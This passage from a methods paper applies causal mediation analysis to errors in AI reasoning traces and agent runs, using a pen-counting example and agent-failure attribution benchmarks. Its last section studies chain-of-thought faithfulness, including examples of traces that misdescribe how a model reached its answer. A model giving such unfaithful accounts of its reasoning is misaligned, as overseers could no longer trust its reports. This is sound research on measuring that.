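Estimating average effects therefore doesn't require the two versions of a run to share random numbers. Shah writes that isolating a step's direct effect calls for shared numbers, which are hard to arrange once the two texts diverge. They are needed to determine what one particular run would have done. For this experiment, the derivation also resolves Robins and Richardson's objection to defining natural effects by random draws, because both definitions give the same average when the noise is fresh.

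Experimenters can easily reuse a random seed by accident, which makes *U*_M and *U*_Y dependent. A seed is a number that determines the whole sequence of random numbers, and many programs let the user set it. If an experimenter uses seed 1 to write a later text and again to get the answer, both calls use the same random numbers. Using a different seed for every call avoids the problem.

Another way to justify transplants avoids counterfactuals that mix two worlds. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) describes separable effects, which treat a cause as two components, one that acts only through the mediator and one that acts only outside it. A trial with four groups could test the assumptions behind this if someone could give the components separately. In medicine such a treatment is usually hypothetical. With a trace, the two components are the version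 of the step in context when the model writes the later text and the version in context when it writes the answer. The four combinations in the pen example are the trial's four groups. The model has to process the whole edited text again before answering, because stored activations for the later text would still carry information from the original step.

The derivation holds for one context at a time. To study many traces, an experimenter should calculate the effects within each trace, using only later texts written for the same question and the same earlier text, and then average the effects across traces.

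### Corrections with several wordings

The formula treats *X* = 0 as one exact piece of text, but "3 × 4 = 12" is only one way to correct the error. Suppose 30 of 100 continuations reach a wrong answer after that wording, but 5 of 100 do after "3 × 4 = 12, not counting the loose pens", because the extra words make the model more likely to include the 6 loose pens. The total effect of the same error is then 0.50 with the first wording and 0.75 with the second. Both figures are correct, but each compares the error with a different correction.

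The simplest remedy is to choose the exact wording before running anything. An alternative is to average over several correct versions that the model wrote itself, which makes the result less dependent on one phrase. But the wording can influence both the later text and the answer, so later text written after a correction must be paired with the same wording when it is put back under the corrected step.

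### Later text that contradicts the step

The transplants for the indirect effect will often place "14 + 6 = 20" directly below "3 × 4 = 12", a combination that the model would almost never write itself. The mediation formula is still correct as arithmetic, but some of its rates describe the model's behavior in a situation that never arises in ordinary use. If the model recalculates in response to the contradiction, the indirect effect will look small, even though text beginning "14 + 6 = 20" may do a lot of harm when it follows the 14 that produced it.

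Broad categories can hide poor overlap. In the pen example, the typical wrong total is 12 when the step gives 12, from forgetting the loose pens, and 20 when the step gives 14. Texts with a wrong total often follow both versions of the step, so grouping them into one category makes the overlap look good.

Mahale measures how plausible such combinations are in a simulated AI agent. An early step retrieves a piece of information and a later step acts on it, usually following it but reversing it 10% of the time. To estimate the direct effect, Mahale redraws the early step and holds the later one at its original value. The agent would have taken the held action about 90% of the time when the redrawn step matches the original, and about 10% of the time when it differs. The average is about 50% however reliably the later step follows the earlier one, so it can't show whether the combinations are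 implausible. The direct effect depends on the cases where the early step changed, which are the implausible ones.

For traces, the experimenter can have the model compute the probability of each transplanted text after the new step and after the original one, which takes one reading of the text and no new generation. The experimenter should report these probabilities separately for each of the four combinations. If a text is far less probable after the new step, the experimenter should either present the result as the effect of editing a finished trace, as a developer does when changing 14 to 12, or use only texts that could plausibly follow either step. Restricting the texts makes the results describe ordinary operation better, but the direct and indirect effects then no longer account for all of the total effect, because the discarded texts carried some of it.

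### A single later step as the mediator

A developer may want to know how much of an error's harm passes through one line, such as the line that totals the pens. Suppose the model sometimes writes a check, such as "let me recount the boxes", between the error and that line. The error makes a check more likely, and the check influences both the total and the answer, so the check is a confounder caused by the error.

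To isolate the effect that runs through the total, the total must be what the model would write after the 14, including any check that the 14 prompts. The answer must otherwise be what the model would give after the 12, including any check that follows the 12. The check therefore has to take its value from the 14 run on the path through the total, and from the 12 run on the path that bypasses the total. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call such a variable a recanting witness and prove that an effect requiring one cannot be identified even with data from every possible experiment.

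Their proof uses two causal models that imply the same results in every experiment but different values for the effect. The table adapts them to the pen example. In each model, the random noise takes one of three equally likely values.

| Noise | Model A, step says 14 | Model A, step says 12 | Model B, step says 14 | Model B, step says 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No check | Check | Check | Check |
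| 2 | Check | No check | Check | No check |
| 3 | Check | No check | No check | No check |

In both models, a check appears in two thirds of runs after the 14 and one third after the 12, so no number of runs can distinguish them. Suppose the answer is wrong half the time when a check is missing from both versions of the run, and never otherwise. In model A, a check is never missing from both versions, so the rate of wrong answers is 0. In model B, a check is missing from both for one of the three noise values, so the rate is 1/6.

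Some narrower questions can still be answered. Avin and colleagues show that, with independent noise, an effect is identified whenever there is no recanting witness, and that every such effect can be isolated by choosing which version of the cause each variable responds to. For example, the experimenter can have the model write the check line (or none) after the 12, change the step to 14 while the model writes the total, and then change it back to 12 for the answer. This measures the harm that goes from the error to the total without passing through the check. Each line is written in only one context, so nothing has to take two values at once.

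The same obstacle affects the four paths that Kundu and colleagues define for two mediators in sequence. In the pen example, the mediators were the working and the stated amount, and the working is a possible recanting witness. The paths could be separated there only because the final answer always repeated the stated amount, so the working could affect the answer only through that amount.

### Ways around the missing pairing

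Each way of keeping a single step as the mediator changes the question or adds an assumption. The simplest assumption, which goes back to Robins, is that the controlled direct effect is the same for every value of the mediator. Imai and colleagues explain that the natural effects are then identified even if the treatment causes a confounder. In the pen example, the controlled direct effect is 1 for later texts that give no total and 0 for the rest, so the assumption is false. It is unlikely to hold for other traces either.

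Interventional effects replace the mediator that a particular run would have had with a random draw. As Zhang, Shan and Li (2026), in *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding*, set out, the required quantity is then identified. For a check *l* and a total *m*, it is

Σ_l Σ_m P(wrong | *x*, *l*, *m*, *C*) × P(*l* | *x*, *C*) × P(*m* | *x*′, *C*).

In practice, the model continues from step *x* and stops before the total. The experimenter then inserts the total from a separate run that continued from step *x*′, regardless of what check that run contained, and has the model answer.

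The cost is that an interventional indirect effect may not be a mediated effect at all. Miles (2022), in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, shows that without stronger assumptions it can be non-zero even when the cause affects no individual through the mediator. The same can happen with traces. Suppose that after the error, the model announces one of two plans, each half the time:

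- With the first plan, it writes a total of 20 after the 14 and 18 after the 12, but works out the answer from the question and gets $36 either way.
- With the second, it recounts the boxes, writes 18 after either version of the step, and bases its answer on that total.

The error doesn't change the answer in either case, so its total effect is zero. But after the 14, half of all totals are 20. A random draw gives a total of 20 to half of the runs with the second plan, and those runs answer $40. A quarter of all answers are then wrong, so the interventional indirect effect is 0.25. Miles also notes that interventional effects generally don't add up to the ordinary total effect, and here they add up to 0.25 instead of zero. An experimenter can detect the problem by shuffling totals among runs from the same version of the step. If that alone changes the rate of wrong answers, the interventional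 effects do not split the real total effect.

Bounding answers the original question with a range. In the table of two models, runs without a check make up one third after the 14 and two thirds after the 12. The share of runs that lack a check in both versions must therefore lie between 0 and 1/3, so the rate of wrong answers lies between 0 and 1/6. Models A and B are at the two ends of these ranges.

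Bounds also help when the later text is the mediator but its noise may be linked to that of the answer. Andrews and Didelez give a version for a mediator with two values, derived by Robins and Richardson. Writing *p*(*m*) for P(*m* | 0) and *q*(*m*) for P(wrong | 1, *m*), it is

Σ_m max(0, *p*(*m*) + *q*(*m*) − 1) ≤ E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))] ≤ Σ_m min(*p*(*m*), *q*(*m*)).

Suppose 65% of later texts written after 12 give the right total and 35% don't. Suppose also that, with 14 as the step, the model answers wrongly 10% of the time when the later text gives the right total and 80% of the time when it doesn't. If the noise in the answer is independent of the later text, the wrong-answer rate for 14 with text written after 12 is 0.65 × 0.1 + 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.345. Without that assumption, the rate could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.45. If the wrong-answer rate for the corrected step with its own text is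 0.30, the direct effect lies between −0.15 and 0.15, so its sign is unknown. But if the model always answers correctly when the later text gives the right total and wrongly when it doesn't, as in the original pen example, both bounds are 0.35, because the step and the later text determine the answer and leave no noise that could be correlated with the later text.

Finally, an experimenter can fix the sampling noise by using the same random numbers for both versions of a run. This shows whether a check appears in both, which is the missing information. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays recovered noise on student writing, with an adjustable setting for how strongly the noise pulls the new text towards the old.

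The split depends on a modelling choice, because the sampling rule determines how the two versions are paired, as it did for the probability of necessity. Suppose the next token after "3 × 4 = 12" is 18 with probability 0.6 and 20 with probability 0.4, and after "3 × 4 = 14" these probabilities are reversed. A common sampler divides the range from 0 to 1 among the candidates and draws one random number. If 18 always comes first in the list, the two versions get the same token 80% of the time. If the sampler lists the more probable candidate first, they never get the same token. The probabilities are the same under both orderings, so no experiment on the model's ordinary output can show which pairing is right. Mahale reports that agreement between paired runs collapses under a sampler that sorts by probability. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* justifies its preference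 for the original token by a property called counterfactual stability, which is reasonable but not implied by the probabilities.

Fixed noise can also hide an effect, so a zero from one replayed run doesn't prove that a step was inert. In Mahale's simulated agent, the retrieval and the action each contribute half of the outcome. In the 10% of runs where the noise makes the action reverse the retrieval, changing the retrieval moves the two halves in opposite directions. The total effect in those runs is zero, even though the direct effect has a magnitude of 0.25.

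### Logs of finished traces

Many developers have thousands of finished traces and no budget for new runs. In such logs, the difficulty of the question can influence the error, the later text and the answer. Errors and wrong answers can then occur together even if no error affects any answer, as in the earlier example of easy and hard questions. Difficulty can also make a mediator look harmful. If a wrong number reappears more often on hard questions, the repetition will seem to cause wrong answers that are really due to the difficulty.

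In principle, a log with the complete text makes it possible to remove the confounding. Given the question and everything before the step, the model samples the step using only fresh random numbers, so the step is as good as randomised. The same is true of each later token, given the text before it. But each exact context usually appears in a log only once, followed by either the 14 or the 12, so there is no matching case with the other value to compare it with. Grouping different questions together would bring the confounding back.

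Weighting methods give extra weight to rare traces that resemble the combination of interest, but they can't create the missing comparisons. *Balancing Weights for Causal Mediation Analysis* (Kawato, 2026) gives an example in which two probabilities of 0.01 in a standard formula produce a weight of 9,900, so a single observation can dominate the estimate. Long texts make this worse. If each of 20 tokens is twice as probable after one version of the step as after the other, the weight for those tokens alone is 2²⁰, about a million. Analysts can reduce the mediator to a category such as "the wrong number reappears", but two texts in that category may affect the answer very differently.

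Survey data can have this problem too. In data on 6,224 students, Chatton and colleagues found 14 subgroups in which one level of the mediator, strong religious involvement, was too rare to support the analysis. They considered the gaps accidental, so a statistical model could reasonably extrapolate across them. Some gaps in a log are structural, because the language model would almost never continue one version of the step with the text that followed the other.

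Analysts who have only logs can at least test how fragile their estimates are. Imai and colleagues say this sensitivity analysis is essential because no one can test the main assumption directly, even in a randomised experiment. Their method calculates how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to link the mediator and the outcome to change the conclusion. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) gives bounds for the same situation, and these also apply when the mediator is a random draw.

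A better use of logs is to choose where to run experiments. If a record includes the full context, the model version and the sampling settings, an experimenter can restart the model just before the error and estimate average effects. To replay one particular run, the experimenter also needs the random numbers, which Mahale's proposed standard for records of AI decisions requires.

### Hidden reasoning, tools and servers

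Some providers show only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it, so the record lacks part of the context. An error can change the hidden text, which can influence both the visible explanation and the answer. The hidden text is then a confounder that is affected by the error and that nobody outside the company can see. A step in the summary might not even appear in the original trace. Transplanting visible text still measures how the model responds to that text, but it doesn't split the effect of the error in the hidden reasoning.

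Zhang and colleagues offer a method for handling unmeasured confounders of this kind. It uses two proxies, observed variables that reflect the hidden one. If the variables are categorical, each proxy needs at least as many categories as the confounder. A short summary has far fewer possible versions than the thousands of words behind it, so the method could work only if a few categories captured everything in the hidden text that matters for both the mediator and the answer. It is much better to study an open model that shows its whole trace.

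Tool calls make a run depend on things outside the model. If the model searches the web during the later text, the results are part of the mediator, and the experimenter should move them with the rest of it. A search service that fails for an hour can damage both the later text and the answer in every run from that hour, which links *U*_M and *U*_Y. Actions such as sending an email or changing a database can also carry over from one run to the next, which removes the advantage that a language model has over a patient. Shah avoids these problems by using simulated tools with reproducible results, though simulated tools may behave differently from real ones.

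Servers also add noise. Shah explains that small rounding differences can change a model's output depending on which other requests the server is handling. This noise is harmless for average effects if it affects all four combinations equally and independently from call to call. Running the combinations in random order makes that more likely, and also protects against a provider updating the model mid-experiment. Holding the noise constant is harder. Mahale attributes the limit on exact replay to the serving software, not to control of the seed. Shah found that a local model does replay exactly when it handles one request at a time with a fixed seed.

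The table gives the status of each assumption in a transplant experiment on a fully visible trace.

| Assumption | Status by design | Sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Holds if the inserted tokens reach the model as its own text | Steps with their own later text give different rates from ordinary continuations | Insert text directly into the trace; fix the wording of the correction |
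| Positivity | The experimenter can create every combination, but some may be implausible | Transplanted text is far less probable after the new step | Report plausibility for each combination; limit the claim to edited traces or to texts that fit both steps |
| No confounding of the step | Holds, because the experimenter sets the step | The two versions differ in question, earlier text, settings or model version | Restart from one saved context; randomise the order of runs |
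| No confounding of later text and answer | Holds if the record contains the whole context | Hidden reasoning, or tools that share a fault | Use an open model; record or simulate tool results |
| Cross-world independence | Holds if the later text and the answer use separate random numbers | Reused seeds, or conditions that persist between calls | Use a new seed for every call; otherwise report bounds |
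| No mediator–outcome confounder caused by the error | Holds for the full later text, but usually fails for a single later step | The model writes other text between the error and the mediator | Use the full later text, interventional effects, bounds or fixed noise |

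## Traces with several errors

The test described so far corrects one wrong step and lets the model write the rest, but many failed traces contain several errors. TRAIL is a collection of 143 traces of AI agents in which people marked the errors. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that 81% of those traces have more than one marked error, and the average is four. Some of these errors are probably inherited from an earlier mistake and would disappear if it were corrected.

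Separate mistakes are common too. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Anthropic's model Claude read 95 failed agent runs. Claude recorded a second, causally independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of them. These are Claude's judgements, which nobody tested by rerunning the agents.

### Joint, redundant and cancelling errors

Correcting two independent errors one at a time can misrepresent how they combine. The tables below use the pen example, where the right answer is $36. They assume that the model always reacts in the same way and that the experimenter sets both steps by hand.

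Joint errors are errors that cause a failure only when they occur together. Suppose a model writes "3 × 4 = 14" and later checks this by adding "4 + 4 + 4 = 14". If only one of these results were wrong, the two would differ, and the model would detect the mismatch and recount correctly.

| Multiplication | Check | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | $36 |
| 14 | 12 | $36, after a recount |
| 12 | 14 | $36, after a recount |
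| 14 | 14 | $40 |

Under the but-for test used in law, an event caused an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Here both errors are but-for causes, because correcting either one gives $36. Each has an effect of 1, so the effects add up to 2, although there is only one failure.

Errors are redundant when each is enough on its own to cause a failure. Suppose the trace contains "3 × 4 = 14" and then the claim that the loose pens are not for sale.

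| Boxed pens | Loose pens for sale? | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Yes | $36 |
| 14 | Yes | $40 |
| 12 | No | $24 |
| 14 | No | $28 |

Correcting either error alone still leaves the answer wrong, so neither is a but-for cause of the failure. An experimenter who tested them separately and recorded only whether the answer was right would conclude that both were inert. The actual answers show that the model was using both errors, because $28 becomes $24 after one correction and $40 after the other.

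Cancelling errors hide each other. Suppose the trace says "3 × 4 = 14" and also misreads the 6 loose pens as 4.

| Boxed pens | Loose pens | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | $36 |
| 14 | 6 | $40 |
| 12 | 4 | $32 |
| 14 | 4 | $36 |

When two errors cancel out, the trace ends with the right answer, and correcting only one of them makes the answer wrong. Each error has an effect of −1 on the rate of wrong answers, so it is neither load-bearing nor inert. In one of the physics solutions described earlier, a wrong factor appeared twice and cancelled out. Anyone who cleans training data by fixing a single flagged step could turn a right answer like this into a wrong one.

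An ordinary rerun doesn't fill in these tables, because the model rewrites everything after the corrected step, including the second error. Suppose the model repeats the second error only 10% of the time, regardless of the first step. The single-error test then gives these total effects:

| Pair of errors | Effect of the first error | Effect of the second error |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.1 | 1 |
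| Redundant | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cancelling | 0.8 | −1 |

In the redundant case, for example, every continuation from "14" ends wrong, but only 10% of those from "12" do, because the model usually includes the loose pens in the sale. The difference of 0.9 is a correct average over what the model would write next, but it doesn't describe the recorded trace, in which the second error occurred.

To fill in a truth table, the experimenter has to write both steps, update any numbers in between that depend on the first, and let the model continue after the second. With two errors, this takes four versions of the trace. Models don't always give the same answer to the same trace, so each cell holds a rate of wrong answers.

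### What accounts of actual causation add

Philosophers have long known that the but-for test fails when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) discusses a house that burns down in fire A shortly before fire B would have reached it. The house would have burned without fire A, yet many juries would call fire A the actual cause. Theories of actual causation are meant to identify which events caused one particular outcome, rather than what generally causes outcomes of that kind.

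Halpern and Pearl describe a case with equations and ask whether the outcome depends on the event once certain other variables are held fixed. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, calls their definitions by far the most influential, although dozens of papers have tried to improve on them. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a simpler version. A set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if:

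1. The events and the outcome all happened.
2. Changing the events would have prevented the outcome, possibly with some other variables frozen at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Every but-for cause meets this definition, so each joint error counts as a cause. Two redundant errors are a cause only as a pair, and each is part of that cause. The earlier versions by Halpern and Pearl also allow other variables to take values they did not actually have. Each redundant error then counts as a cause by itself, because the answer depends on it once the other is corrected.

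Freezing matters when one error is only a backup, like fire B. Suppose the trace falsely states that the shop always takes in at least $40, then writes "3 × 4 = 14" and reaches $40. If the model had written 12, it would have got $36 and then raised its answer to $40 to meet the supposed minimum. Correcting either error alone still gives $40, so the truth table has the same pattern of right and wrong answers as for redundant errors. But in this trace the model never raised its answer. If we freeze that fact, changing 14 to 12 gives $36, so the 14 is a cause. The false minimum is not a cause, because removing it leaves the 14, which still gives $40.

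This explains how the recorded run went wrong, but a developer who corrected only the 14 would still get $40. The verdict also depends on which variables the analyst includes. Without a variable for whether the model raised its answer, the pair would count as the cause under the definition. Halpern and Pearl accept this and say that people should argue about which causal model describes the situation better.

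### The decisive step

Developers of AI agents often want a single step to blame. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced Who&When, a benchmark of 184 annotated failures in systems where several agents work together. A mistake is decisive if correcting it turns the failure into a success. Writing *Z* = 1 for a failed run and *Z* = 0 for a successful one, the mistake at step *t* of run *τ* is decisive if

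*Z*(*τ*) = 1 and *Z*(*τ* with step *t* corrected) = 0.

If several errors qualify, the label goes to the earliest. In the joint case, both errors qualify, so the multiplication gets the label because it is the earlier one, although correcting the check would work equally well.

In the redundant case, whether an error is decisive depends on how the later steps change after it is corrected. The definition keeps the earlier steps and adjusts the later ones "accordingly to ensure correctness", so correcting the 14 would also remove the later mistake about the loose pens. This makes the 14 decisive. Taken literally, this clause would make even a harmless slip decisive if it came first, because correcting it would remove every later mistake too. The annotators probably did not apply it that way, since they had to select the most severe mistakes.

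Three experts assigned the labels by judgement, without carrying out the corrections. They spent about 84 hours reading the logs, marked between 15% and 30% of their annotations as uncertain, and settled those by discussion.

Wang and colleagues compared 88 of these labels with Claude's judgment of where the error entered. Claude chose an earlier step in 37 runs and a later step in 11. It often chose the earlier step because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that the labelled step acted on. In most of the 11 runs, the labelled step was a real error, but the agents later repaired it and a different error caused the failure. If Claude was right, some labels mark inert errors.

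Using a simple text search, Wang and colleagues also found that in 26 of the 58 runs from one hand-built system, a content filter at the model provider crashed the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. In 21 of those 25 runs, the labeled error belongs to another agent, but correcting that agent's step would help only if the new run avoided the crash.

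Some later methods keep the counterfactual definition but don't carry out the correction. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) have a language model read the log and estimate which correction would have reversed the failure. They argue that replays can give unstable results because changing one step alters later prompts, tool results and coordination. That is a good reason to run many continuations, but a model that reads only the log still has to predict those same changes.

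### How often replay confirms a decisive step

Naagarajan and Streif examined failed runs on τ-bench, a test in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline or retail customers. A run succeeds if the database ends in the right state. For each failed run, they asked after every step whether a reference list of correct database changes could still produce that state. A decisive step is one where the answer changes from yes to no.

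Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a step that made the goal unreachable. In the other 530, the goal was still reachable at the end, but the agent had stopped or handed the customer to a human. The proportion varied greatly by domain, with similar variation on other benchmarks.

| Benchmark and domain | Agent | Failures checked | Share with a verified decisive step |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | Llama-3.1-8B | 154 | 36.4% |
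| τ-bench, retail | Llama-3.1-8B | 442 | 2.3% |
| τ²-bench, retail | GPT-4.1 | 60 | 63.3% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | GPT-4.1 | 199 | 87.4% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repair | CoderForge-32B | 198 | 7.6% |

The share also depends on how a decisive step is defined. On SWE-bench, a step counts as decisive if the reference repair no longer makes the software pass its tests. If the repair only has to fit the altered files, the share rises from 7.6% to 52.4%.

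The check finds the point where the reference changes stop working, but it never reruns the agent with a corrected step. The 11.1% therefore does not mean that correcting a step would have been useless in the remaining failures. Replacing the hand-off with the missing database change might well have turned many of them into successes.

For failures without a verified step, Naagarajan and Streif follow convention and label the point where the agent gave up. In the groups of runs where most failures are of this kind, always choosing the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time. On failures with a verified step, it does about as well as chance.

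A trace of pure reasoning has no real equivalent of this point of no return. An agent can't take back a refund it has sent, but a model that has written "3 × 4 = 14" can still write "no, that should be 12".

A single trace can also fail by omission. If the model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and "12 × $2 = $24", both lines are true, but they leave out the loose pens. There is no wrong line to correct, so the experimenter has to insert the missing step.

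### Scoring a correction by its result

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue that a label based on a finished transcript can't show whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to restore the agent's situation partway through a run, change only the suspected cause, and let the same agent continue. They also want researchers to measure how closely a restored run matches the original.

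Their own test shows why. They restored saved copies of 24 situations in a simulated environment whose tools fail at random, and continued each with a fixed sequence of correct actions. The copies always agreed with one another but differed from the original run in 9 situations when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed the differences. The final grades were identical throughout, so comparing only the grades would have missed the problem.

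This matters less for a trace without tools, because the model can continue from the text alone, and estimating average effects doesn't require the original random numbers.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, turn this kind of replay into a benchmark. Small models act as agents in a simulated online shop, where they pay compensation for late deliveries or process product recalls, and a program checks the result. Another model reads a failed run and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the replacement, and lets the original agent continue five times. It does the same with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is

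causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action.

This is the total effect from the single-error test, measured with successes instead of failures. The placebo matters because restarting the agent at a random step with its original action led to success 27.7% of the time.

The 13 diagnosing models scored between 32.3 and 51.3 points on 62 failures. No difference between models was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, and Canale and Soulis suggest that some failures combine several independent mistakes.

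The rules allow only one replacement, which is enough for joint errors but fixes redundant errors only if the agent avoids the other error when it continues. This is unlikely because the researchers selected failures that recurred in at least two of three fresh attempts. A model can therefore identify one of two redundant errors correctly and still score zero.

Replays can also show that a failure has more than one good repair point. In one run, the agent had not sent a customer the required email. Nine models replaced the email at step 43, and four or five of the five continuations succeeded. Two others had the agent look up an order at step 34, and three of five continuations succeeded. A benchmark with one correct label would mark one of these repairs wrong.

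Scoring models by agreement would change their ranking too. GPT-6 Astra most often picked the step that the other models preferred, but it came eighth on causal repair.

### Dividing the effect with Shapley values

When several errors cause a failure together, Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the total effect among them. Let *v*(*S*) be the rate of wrong answers when the errors in set *S* remain and all the others are corrected. With *n* errors, the share of error *i* is

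φ_i = Σ_S [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i* added) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum covers every set *S* of the other errors. In other words, start with a fully corrected trace, put the errors back one at a time in a random order, and record how much each one raises the rate of wrong answers. An error's share is its average over all orders. For the joint errors in the pen example, there are two orders:

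| Order | Added by the multiplication | Added by the check |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, then check | 0 | 1 |
| Check, then multiplication | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The shares add up to the total effect of 1, so they avoid the double counting of the but-for test.

Shah tested a version of this in Causal Agent Replay, which has the agent redraw a step instead of correcting it, so the step can fail again. In a synthetic three-step process, the outcome was bad only if both of the first two steps failed. The estimated shares for the three steps were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. They summed to 0.909, compared with a calculated total of 1 − *q*² = 0.91.

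That total corresponds to *q* = 0.3, where *q* is the chance that a redrawn step fails again. With both bad steps kept, the outcome is always bad. With both redrawn, it is bad with probability 0.3² = 0.09. With one kept and one redrawn, it is bad with probability 0.3. Each step's exact share is therefore

½ × [(0.3 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.3)] = 0.455.

Testing one step at a time overcounts the steps' combined effect. Redrawing the first step and everything after it lowers the rate of bad outcomes by 0.91, and redrawing from the second step lowers it by 0.70. These add up to 1.61, but a rate can't fall by more than 1. Shah reports the same kind of overcounting. The test confirms that the estimator works when the structure is simple and known, but it did not involve a language model.

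Reruns take up most of the computation. With *n* errors there are 2^*n* combinations, so 10 errors and 100 continuations of each combination would take 102,400 continuations. Correcting the errors one at a time takes only 11 versions of the trace and 1,100 continuations. Shah reduces the number of continuations needed for Shapley values by sampling random orders. With 10 errors, 200 orders and 5 continuations per version, that still takes 11,000 continuations. The tool doesn't reuse results between orders, because reuse would make the confidence intervals misleadingly narrow.

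A more basic objection is that equal shares divide credit for the failure, while a developer wants the smallest set of corrections that works. Redundant errors also get 0.5 each, because whichever is restored first causes the whole failure. Joint and redundant errors therefore have the same Shapley values, although a joint pair needs only one correction and a redundant pair needs two. Cancelling errors get 0 each, the same as two errors that have no effect.

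Degree of responsibility distinguishes joint from redundant errors. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018) illustrates it with elections, where each voter on the winning side is less responsible for an 11–0 victory than for a 6–5 one. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives the formula as 1/(*N* + 1), where *N* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the event. In the 11–0 vote, five other votes must change before one voter's choice matters, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. The 2014 paper calls this definition naive, but it works well for the pairs of errors here.

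| Pair of errors | But-for causes of a wrong answer | Shapley values | Degree of responsibility | Smallest repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | Both | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | Either error |
| Redundant | Neither | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Both errors |
| Cancelling | None, as the answer is right | 0 and 0 | Does not apply | None |

For longer lists of errors, a developer can search for a repair directly. The developer first corrects every known error and checks that the model now usually gets the right answer. If it doesn't, the list is incomplete or the question is too hard for the model. If it does, the developer puts the errors back one at a time, correcting an error again if failures return and leaving it in otherwise. For 10 errors this takes 11 versions of the trace, the same as testing each error separately. The search finds one error to correct in the joint case and both in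 the redundant case.

The result may not be the smallest repair. Suppose a trace fails whenever error A occurs together with B or C. Correcting A alone would be enough, but if the developer puts A back first, the trace still succeeds, and the search ends up correcting both B and C. Trying several orders makes the search more likely to find the smaller repair. Errors that cancel each other out can also mislead the search, because putting one back may cause a failure that disappears when the other returns.

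## What faithfulness experiments say about an error

The experiments described so far measure whether correcting an error changes the answer. Researchers edit traces in much the same way to study faithfulness, the degree to which a written trace reflects the process that produced the answer. A step can influence an answer even if the trace misdescribes how, so an error's influence and a trace's faithfulness have to be judged separately.

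The table shows that all four combinations can occur in the pen example. Its third column is stipulated because nobody could determine its values from the text.

| Trace and error | What the model writes | How it reached the answer | Answer after correcting 14 to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, load-bearing | "3 × 4 = 14", "14 + 6 = 20", $40 | It followed the lines as written | $36 |
| Faithful, inert | "3 × 4 = 14", "no, that should be 12", "12 + 6 = 18", $36 | It noticed the slip and used the 12 | $36, as before |
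| Unfaithful, load-bearing | "3 × 4 = 14", "counting every pen afresh gives 20", $40 | It added 6 to the 14 and counted nothing afresh | $36 |
| Unfaithful, inert | "3 × 4 = 14", "14 + 6 = 20", $36 | It worked from the question and ignored both lines | $36, as before |

Rerunning the model fills in the last column, which is enough to classify the error, but judging faithfulness also requires the third column. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) had no separate way to find out how the model really reasoned, and they name this as a key limitation of their tests in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

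Some papers define faithfulness differently. *LIFT* (Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) defines a trace as faithful if the answer causally depends on its steps, which would make the trace with the invented recount faithful. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a trace as faithful if it gives a valid or reasonable argument for the conclusion. By that standard, even the first trace is doubtful, because its argument relies on 3 × 4 = 14.

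### Four tests from 2023

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Its traces averaged four sentences. The researchers designed each of their four tests to rule out one way a trace could be unfaithful, not to prove a trace faithful.

In early answering, the experimenter cuts the trace after each sentence and has the model answer immediately. The score is the area over a curve that plots how often the model gives the same answer as it does with the full trace. The score is 0 if cutting the trace never changes the answer, and higher if the answer depends on later sentences. Scores ranged from 0.02 on easy school science questions to 0.44 on algebra word problems. On the algebra problems, the trace changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three of the science sets.

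This test compares the model's answer after the rest of the trace with its answer after no further text, so it measures the influence of all the later text together. Measuring the indirect effect of a particular step would require a comparison with the text that follows a corrected step. If the pen trace ends at $40 but the model answers $36 when cut off after "3 × 4 = 14", then something later in the trace affected the answer, but the test can't show whether the 14 did.

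The adding-mistakes experiment is the closest to the rerun test. Another model writes a wrong version of one sentence, and the tested model continues from there to a new answer. Because the tested model writes new text after the error, this estimates a total effect, but it is the effect of replacing the original sentence with a planted error. Scores ranged from 0.07 on the easy science questions to 0.52 on algebra, and were higher than the early-answering scores on all eight sets.

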